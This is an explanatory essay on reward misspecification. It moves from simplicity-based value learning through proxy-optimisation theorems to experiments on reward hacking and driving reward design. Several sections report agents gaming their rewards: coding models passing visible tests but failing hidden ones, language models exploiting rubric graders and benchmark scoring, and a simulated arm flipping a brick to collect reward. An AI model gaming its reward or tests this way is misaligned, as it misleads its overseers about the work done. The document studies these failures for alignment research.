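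In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a natural language mathematically, on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. He studied a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random, hoping it would settle into a stable distribution that gave natural computers the highest probability. He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all computers, and he thinks every other attempt to remove the constants fails for the same reason. Restricting the set of computers can help in some situations, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

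Delahaye and Zenil got a more encouraging result from a very small experiment. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of one tiny type and 256 simple cellular automata, which are a different kind of computer, and counted how often each kind produced each short string. A string that many machines produce should be simple. Once they grouped strings with their mirror images and their complements (0s and 1s exchanged), the counts from both kinds of computer put the three-bit strings in the same order. So languages that nobody designed with a particular answer in mind can give the same ranking of simplicity. However, three-bit strings are far simpler than reward functions.

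### Short wishes with long meanings

English has a short expression for almost everything people want, so a wish stated in English can look simpler than it is. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. In the example, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and asks for her distance from the building's centre to increase. The device fulfils the request by making the gas main explode, which throws her body into the air.

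In Yudkowsky's example, a user wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building. If the user rules out explosions, she might still fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition excludes one bad outcome, but the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog, and how many strangers it would be acceptable to endanger. Yudkowsky concludes that human judgements have a finite but not small Kolmogorov complexity.

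The story shows convincingly that distance is a bad proxy for rescue. It doesn't measure the complexity of human values, and by the invariance theorem any such measurement would depend on the language used to describe them. His claim is best read as being about languages without human concepts built in. "Get my mother out" is an adequate instruction to another person, because the listener already knows nearly everything it leaves out.

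In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the argument to learned features. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines be trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines then be built to value human happiness as the first machines recognised it. Yudkowsky objected that the more intelligent machines might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would not make a mistake that is obvious to any human.

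Yudkowsky replies that the training examples alone don't determine which classifier the machine learns. Suppose three smiles are labelled positive and a collection of frowns, cats, boats and cars negative. A classifier that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does one that also accepts microscopic smiley faces. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 raised to that number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles, so how the learner classifies images unlike those it has seen depends almost entirely on its built-in biases. A person rejects the microscopic face at once because it isn't what they want from the machine. Yudkowsky calls words like "smile" or "good" in such proposals magical categories, "simple little words" that are relied on to specify everything the machine should aim for.

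Experts may overlook this because the brain computes how good an outcome is and people are aware only of the result. They experience goodness as a single quality, roughly like red, so they expect a machine to learn it from a few examples, as it could learn red. But the boundary between good and bad outcomes depends on everything a person values, including considerations that come up only when they meet an unfamiliar case. This explanation is only a plausible story about the mind, but recognising a face also feels effortless, and it took decades to program.

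### Why simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes

If people can't write down what they want, a machine might work it out from how they behave. But people make mistakes, so the machine has to infer both the person's reward and the way they turn it into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

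Behaviour alone puts no limit on the reward R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and returns the person's policy π. This is true even if the machine can predict the person perfectly in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward doesn't solve the problem either.

Suppose the cup's owner always carries her coffee around the laptop, except when the phone rings, when she carries it over the laptop. The following five explanations all predict her behaviour perfectly.

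| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks high reward but is prone to distraction | Favours keeping coffee away from the laptop | She wants the laptop safe and slips when the phone rings |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Cutting across when the phone rings is exactly what she wants |
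| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she likes least |
| The distracted planner, with its reward multiplied by −1 | Favours holding coffee over the laptop | She wants coffee over the laptop and nearly always fails |

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair reproduces her behaviour, π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three explanations in the middle of the table add a few short instructions to π, which puts their complexity within a small constant of the minimum. The last explanation adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so its complexity is almost the same, although its reward is the exact opposite.

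Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, people's offers for goods shifted with the digits of their social security numbers, and an adequate planner would have to account for why this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person on different occasions, so someone has to choose among them. Their argument for this greater complexity is informal, and they label it a conjecture. The problem would remain even if the sensible explanation were as simple as any other, because its mirror image would be equally simple.

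Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language. In a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single symbol "0", the simplest pair is the right one, but a designer would have to know the right pair already to build such a language. Their theorems assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum are short. People do manage to judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation. An assumption such as "ringing phones distract people" would settle the owner's case, but it can't come from a preference for short programs.

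### When the definition is already paid for

The best reply to the hidden-complexity argument is that human concepts are complex, but a reward's description doesn't have to include that complexity. *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?*, a 2012 post, proposes measuring the complexity of a concept x relative to what a learner already knows, y: K(x | y) = K(x + y) − K(y), where x + y is the two joined together. This is the chain rule again, but here it reduces what the designer has to specify. Suppose a machine compresses a huge collection of photographs, text and historical records. A concept of "person" makes the collection much shorter to describe, so the machine will acquire one whatever its goals are. A category such as "smile on a person's face" then takes only the few extra bits needed to combine concepts the machine already has.

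The natural abstraction hypothesis, a name associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a broader version of this idea. It holds that many different learners in the same world will arrive at much the same abstractions, because those abstractions carry the information useful for prediction. If so, Lewis was right in a practical sense, because there would be a favoured vocabulary that learners would find on their own, and it would contain "laptop" as well as "mass".

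The post offers an argument but no experiment. It relies on a quantity that nobody can compute, though it suggests practical data compression as a substitute. Large language models have since made its premise much easier to believe, because they use words such as "laptop" and "spill" competently even though their developers didn't define them.

A commenter on the post objected that people form categories because they are useful for human activities as well as because they are simple, so a learner might need human purposes to form the same ones. The author replied that even a machine whose goals had nothing to do with people would need the category "person" to make sense of human records. That seems right for "person" and "laptop", but it is less clear for "good". Representing what people call good would help a model predict human writing, but that concept can differ from the one a designer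 wants, most obviously where people are mistaken or have never considered the case.

In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, Yudkowsky concedes that a superintelligence could understand human values, but he says the post was never about that, only about how much it takes to make one want them. On that reading, the reply and the original argument are compatible, because even if a trained model contains the concept, the reward must still refer to it.

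In bits, referring to a concept is cheap. If a model distinguishes a million concepts, a label for one of them takes about 20 bits, compared with 16 million for the laptop classifier. But the designer doesn't have a list of labels, and has to pick out the concept with examples. In the best case each yes-or-no example eliminates half of the candidates, so 20 would be enough. An example on which all the remaining candidates agree eliminates none. On a table with one laptop, "over the laptop", "over electronics" and "over something the owner wants to keep dry" agree every time, and a thousand more trips across that table won't separate them. Putting a phone or a paper letter on the table would. To choose such a test, the designer has to think of the difference first. (Probes, which try to read a concept directly from a model's internal activity, face the same choice between candidates that agree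 on the available examples.)

Labels for some cases can't be collected in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a classifier trained on scenes from ancient Greece to distinguish living people from dead ones. Nobody there was breathing on life support with a destroyed brain, so the labels give no information about whether switching off the machine would be killing. People had to work that out by moral argument when the technology arrived.

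Checking the chosen concept is difficult for a related reason, which Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) make precise in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider a world with finitely many states, each of which humans value between 0 and 1, and an agent whose values agree with the humans' on all but a small fraction of states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if optimising them without limit drives human value to its minimum. If humans rate no state as a 1 and don't value all states equally, one wrongly valued state is enough to make catastrophic values possible.

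In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will cause it. If humans instead rate some states as perfect, in most cases the agent must get all of those wrong and one more, so a catastrophe is possible only when errors are more common.

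Random testing is unlikely to catch a single error. The grid version of the cup task had 20,000 states. An engineer who checks 1,000 of them at random has a 95% chance of missing the one where the concept is wrong, but an arm that searches for the highest reward will go to that state if the error makes it look best. Cross and colleagues prove only that such errors can exist, not that training tends to produce them. The catastrophes they describe also depend on unlimited optimisation, whereas a real arm may be unable to reach the bad state.

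## What happens when the reward leaves out something people care about?

The arm whose reward has no laptop feature carries coffee over the keyboard because that route is 0.2 metres shorter. If the laptop sat in a corner that no short route crossed, the same reward would do no harm. The harm from an omission depends on whether the agent can earn more reward by giving up what the reward leaves out.

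In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe each state of the world as a list of L numbers, called attributes. A person wants every attribute to be as high as possible, so the utility they get from a state, U, rises with each one. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

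The person gives a robot a proxy utility that rises with J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The robot changes the state gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy utility is as close to its maximum as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about the path.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy couldn't have been at its maximum.

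In the cup task, the arm shortens its path by going over the laptop, which puts the laptop at risk. In the earlier lamp example, the two routes were mirror images, so going over the laptop saved no distance. The theorem doesn't apply there, and the arm might take either route.

### A recommender that goes too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The person values ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), and utility is their sum. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

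Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can go below zero, and the robot raises A and B together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility at first rises with the proxy, until the system reaches the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. The person ends up worse off than at the start only in about the last 1% of the proxy's increase, so a robot that stopped slightly short of the proxy's maximum would have done no net harm.

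Utility rises and then falls because the attributes' sensitivity changes. Sensitivity is the paper's term for the utility an attribute adds per unit of the constraint it uses up, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which here is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 1/2 for A and B but only 1/14 for C and D, so moving resources to A and B raises utility. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and moving more resources to A and B lowers utility. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair in their version of the example, and each one eventually took utility below its starting level.

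### What "arbitrarily low" requires

Losing 1.9 from a starting utility of 16 is not catastrophic, but the paper's main theorem, which requires two conditions, concerns "arbitrarily low overall utility".

The first is compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the floors, must include its own boundary and must not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction has to make it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example where this fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot can keep lowering x and raising y by the same amount, and every such swap raises utility, so leaving x out of the proxy is harmless.

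The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Another of Neth's examples shows why. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. If y can't go below 0, the robot stops with x and utility both at about 4.25. With a floor of −10, utility ends at about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, at about −95.7. A low enough floor lets utility end up below any given level, but any particular floor still limits the possible loss.

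The proof uses compactness, which guarantees that the possible states with utility of at least u include one with the highest proxy value among them. If the floor is low enough, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one from that state, which pushes the proxy above that highest value. A robot that keeps optimising the proxy must eventually pass this value too, and the state's utility is then below u.

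The recommender example can't illustrate this part because it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as doing so. The sum of squares rises with an attribute only when the attribute is positive. A diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3. Lowering the floors below zero therefore frees no resources, and the robot still stops at a utility of 14.1.

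### Protecting the unmentioned, or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One lets the reward refer to the full state and requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. The proxy then equals the person's utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

Holding the unlisted attributes fixed prevents the loss but can also rule out any gain. In the recommender example, holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and (1, 1) is already the best use of the remaining two, so the robot cannot improve anything. The paper acknowledges that it is also hard to make a robot avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

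The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough on its own, because between revisions the robot might severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy. They prove that if the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the robot moves slowly relative to how often the proxy is revised, utility rises whenever the proxy does.

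In the recommender, this means optimising A and B and stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5). The guarantee can stop applying earlier from other starting points. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no two are more sensitive than the rest, although utility is only 19.2.

Combining the remedies works better. At each step, the proxy includes only two attributes, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot keeps the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it can trade diversity for revenue until it reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Engagement quality is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and trading between them leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state.

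Neth objects that whoever chooses these proxies must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every step. People use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", which means building the best proxy available and stopping as soon as things get worse. A person then needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling. In the table above, the robot would stop at 20. But some effects arrive late. The cup's owner, for example, may not learn that the arm's routes have got worse until the coffee spills. Other causes can also raise or lower utility at the same time.

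### When does an omission do harm?

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak, because it can hold even when a floor keeps the person from ending up worse off. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a floor of zero, a robot that starts at (2, 2) raises utility from 4 to 4.25. A robot that starts at (3, 3) stops in the same place but lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why utility falls in only one of them.

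In another way the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Every possible state meets any utility level below that limit, and once the floors are ignored these states extend downwards forever. Neth shows this by passing x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. Compactness then fails, even though the person still ranks all outcomes the same way and the robot does the same damage.

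He prefers two conditions that depend less on the numerical scale:

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state that puts it at its floor is worse than the present one.

Optimising the proxy drives the attributes it omits to their lowest possible values. If Minimal Balance holds, the robot therefore misses the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, it eventually leaves the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

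Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It fails at the recommender's starting point, because even with well-being at its minimum, (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) has a utility of 17.3, which is higher than 16. The robot still ends below 16 because it drives diversity to zero too. The condition also assumes much of what it is meant to establish. Its advantage is that a designer can apply it to a real case by asking whether the result would be worse than the current state if the omitted feature were at its minimum, however well everything else went. For a laptop and a route that is 0.2 metres shorter, the answer is plainly yes.

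The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible utility and the utility the proxy leads to. In the recommender, this gap is 5.9. Actual proxy loss is measured from the starting state instead, and is 1.9. By Neth's reasoning, the designers should specify all four attributes if doing so uses up less than 5.9 in utility.

Economists had studied the first kind of loss long before. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI agents that divide a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality. In their model, the agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and weight 1 − λ to what the designer wants, so it still puts some effort into the dimensions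 that nobody evaluates. They prove that the resulting allocation is always worse than the best one.

The recommender fits this model if each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5 and the evaluation weighting A and B correctly, the agent chooses about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), for a utility of 19, which is below the ideal 20 but well above the starting 16. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but under their theorem the distortion can be small and the agent can be clearly better than no agent.

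They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Each pair of tools that interact adds a dimension of quality, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. This argument doesn't account for how much each dimension matters, so evaluation could cover a tiny share of the dimensions and still cover most of what the designer values.

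### Mentioning everything can still fail

A proxy can include everything people care about and still be wrong. Neth distinguishes subset proxies, which ignore some attributes, from simplified proxies, which include every attribute but combine them in a cruder formula, such as x + y in place of a weighted sum. A third kind, the correlated proxy, measures something different that usually accompanies the goal, such as average speed when the goal is short commutes. The first theorem also covers correlated proxies, because its proof needs the proxy to rise only with the attributes it includes.

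That theorem does not cover simplified proxies, but Cross and colleagues address a broad class that includes them. Their tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute the person cares about but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, every efficient state maximizes some tradeoff proxy. The worst outcome of optimizing such a proxy is therefore the efficient state that the person likes least.

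In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. Some proxy rewards that trade off the two goals lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible with satisfaction at the bottom of the scale, even though more satisfaction always raises its score.

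The same thing can happen in the recommender. The proxy 100A + B + C + D includes all four attributes, but its best state is about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 reached by ignoring diversity and well-being. The error has to be large to do this much damage, since only doubling the weight on A leaves utility at 18.9.

Including every attribute in the reward guarantees that the agent heads for an efficient state, so it won't waste resources. The agent could drive human value to its absolute minimum only if the set of possible states included one that was neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other. Cross and colleagues consider such a set possible but not natural.

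Like their result on a single wrongly valued state, this theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a bad proxy. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might yield. A natural choice would favour simple functions, but as Cross and colleagues point out, each function's probability would then depend on the programming language used to define simplicity. Changing the language can change a function's complexity by up to the constant in the invariance theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is stronger in this respect, because under its conditions every incomplete proxy fails.

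### Nine wrong rewards

Experiments give some idea of how often wrong rewards do harm. In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on the nine misspecified proxies introduced earlier and scored them on the true reward. For each proxy, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Environment | Type of error | What the proxy does | True reward drops? | Sudden shift? |
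|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Replaces commute time with average speed | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Misweighting | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
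| Atari | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost matches the theory most closely. It rewards low infection and light restrictions. Larger networks learned to tighten restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But strict rules are unpopular when few infections are visible, and the proxy had no term for that. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more than the smaller networks' did.

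The Atari proxy with the shooting penalty did not cause this harm. It rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive without flying.) A wrong reward can work well when it encourages the skills that earn the true reward.

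The four misweightings are effectively tradeoff proxies, and only one of them did harm as the networks grew. Damaging weights may therefore be less common than the existence theorem might suggest, though four cases are very weak evidence.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. The shifts are worrying because they would have been hard to predict from tests on smaller networks. The researchers also built detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but no detector was reliable on every task. One scored 88% on the epidemic task but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, where 50% on either task is what guessing would score.

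Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that exploited them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain how this can happen. A designer picks a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when an optimised agent reaches situations that human drivers almost never create, such as cars stopped indefinitely on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

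Their remedy is to maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

Here J is the expected return, scaled by 1 − γ, and χ² measures how far the agent's distribution of states and actions departs from the base policy's. A weaker correlation calls for a larger λ. They tested this in three of the 2022 environments, among others, with these median true rewards (in thousands for traffic and insulin):

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
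|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The second row confirms the original finding for traffic and the epidemic. The insulin result is a new case because the true reward is now health and the proxy prioritizes cost. The penalty prevented the collapse in all three environments, but in the epidemic it recovered little of the improvement possible with the true reward. The penalty limits political cost by keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour, even though the agent's reward omits that cost.

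### Do more capable agents exploit omissions more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to increase with model size. More precise control in the traffic task and more accurate infection data in the epidemic task also lowered the true reward, which supported the idea that capability was the cause. Results from work with language models in 2026 are more mixed.

*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a set of tests to pass and then scores their programs on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though the gap never reached zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar trend in models that process images and text. With the better of two reward designs and clean data, the reward hacking rate fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion.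 The weaker design gave a misleading signal at every model size.

Other results are closer to the 2022 ones. In the environment used in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a threshold in model size, at rates of 0.48 for 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for 14 billion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader and checked the results with a panel of stronger models. The larger models gave better answers, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

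A likely reason for the disagreement is that more capable agents are better at finding gaps in the reward, but more capable language models also have more knowledge of what the task is for. The 2022 networks could only get better at finding gaps, because the proxy was their only source of information about the goal. A coding model has been trained on a great deal of good software before it sees the tests, so it can often write a program that does what the user wanted.

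None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture, and the tasks differ too. It cites one comparison within a single model family, on a tool-use benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, the same model after further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the amount of training against a reward is a separate cause of hacking, which comparing model sizes alone would miss.

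## What do hand-written reward features take for granted?

A hand-written reward is usually a short formula, and much of the difficulty lies in the terms it doesn't define. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only finished stacks taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added a reward of 0.125 for getting the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it.

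The researchers' grasping reward counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they reasoned that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. One version they tried during design measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over.

According to *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), the reward measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, its bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. That description makes height look like a substitute for "stacked", but a commenter on a repost corrected this. The arm received a fixed grasping reward whenever the bottom face was above 3 centimetres, so height stood in for "grasped". Stacking had its own reward, which a flipped brick doesn't earn.

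This is a misnamed primitive, like the two versions of "distance from laptop". A high bottom face indicates a lifted brick as long as the brick stays the right way up, but the reward didn't include that condition. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller definition of "stacked" would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

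Popov and colleagues also saw the arm grasp the brick in ways that made stacking impossible. In another case, it held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. These problems were fixable, and the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The researchers also found that the arm could learn from the stacking reward alone when training episodes started partway along successful attempts, so they had only one primitive to define.

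### A review of driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. The team examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

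| Check | What it looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of an outcome, without a guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 publications clearly rewarded driving style; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference ordering | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the test |
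| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more risk than people would accept | All 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant catastrophes, but one racing car kept to the centre of the track at the cost of a better line |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but are absent | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count; a crash penalty and a repair bill would overlap |
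| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or task | 9 of 10 |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards give the crash the higher return. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, for example, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which ranges from 0 to 1. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none. The crash also ends the episode, and losing the points for the rest of the route discourages crashing far more than the penalty does. But that loss gives the car no reason to stay parked if driving is certain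 to end in a crash.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the two options are equal when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is a trip's return. In an example from the review, the returns are −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash, so p is 0.25. That means one successful trip for every three crashes. If the route is 1 kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the car drives about 0.83 kilometres per crash.

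Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human crash rates. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The comparison is rough, since they had to assume some route lengths and estimated the drunk driver's risk by multiplying the ordinary teenage crash rate by 37. They also say that one of the rewards, written for a racing video game, shouldn't be held to real-world safety standards. But moderate errors in these estimates would not close such a large gap.

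A designer might keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an untrained agent that crashes constantly could learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a more competent policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training. These tests mainly expose bad weights, which a larger crash penalty could fix without any new features.

### What "collision" and "progress" leave out

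Changing the weights does not settle what counts as a collision. One reward in the review subtracts 10 points for a crash at any speed, while another imposes a penalty that grows with the square of the speed. A third subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. It also subtracts 100 for overlapping the pavement, so putting a wheel over the kerb is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian.

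A single collision feature cannot distinguish a scratched bumper from a death. Knox and colleagues suggest dividing it into separate measures of harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and the cost of repairing the car. Even these measures would miss some harm if the sensors recorded only the car's own contacts, because a car that brakes sharply can cause a pile-up behind it without touching anything.

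A feature for "progress" can also miss what passengers value. The obvious choice is the fraction of the route completed at each step, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. Knox and colleagues point out that this feature gives the same expected total to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. The value of being dropped off somewhere depends on what the passenger can do there and on the purpose of the trip. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack.

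These considerations make it hard to write a good progress feature using only the car's position. A car can't normally know why its passenger is travelling, though Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to report when a trip is especially important. Passenger experience is also hard to capture. A late but safe stop can frighten passengers who don't know whether the driver has seen the obstacle, and a collision feature doesn't measure that fear.

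One proposal in the review is to express every outcome in money, so that designers can add them up without inventing weights. Some of the necessary estimates already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing small reductions in the risk of death. A common unit would make the trade-offs easier to defend, but designers would still need to choose which outcomes to include and work out how to measure them.

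### Reward machines and their labels

Reward machines, small automata that keep track of past events, make the division between a formula and its primitives explicit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) pairs each automaton with a labelling function. After each step, this function returns the events that are true, such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office". The automaton uses these events to change state and determine the reward.

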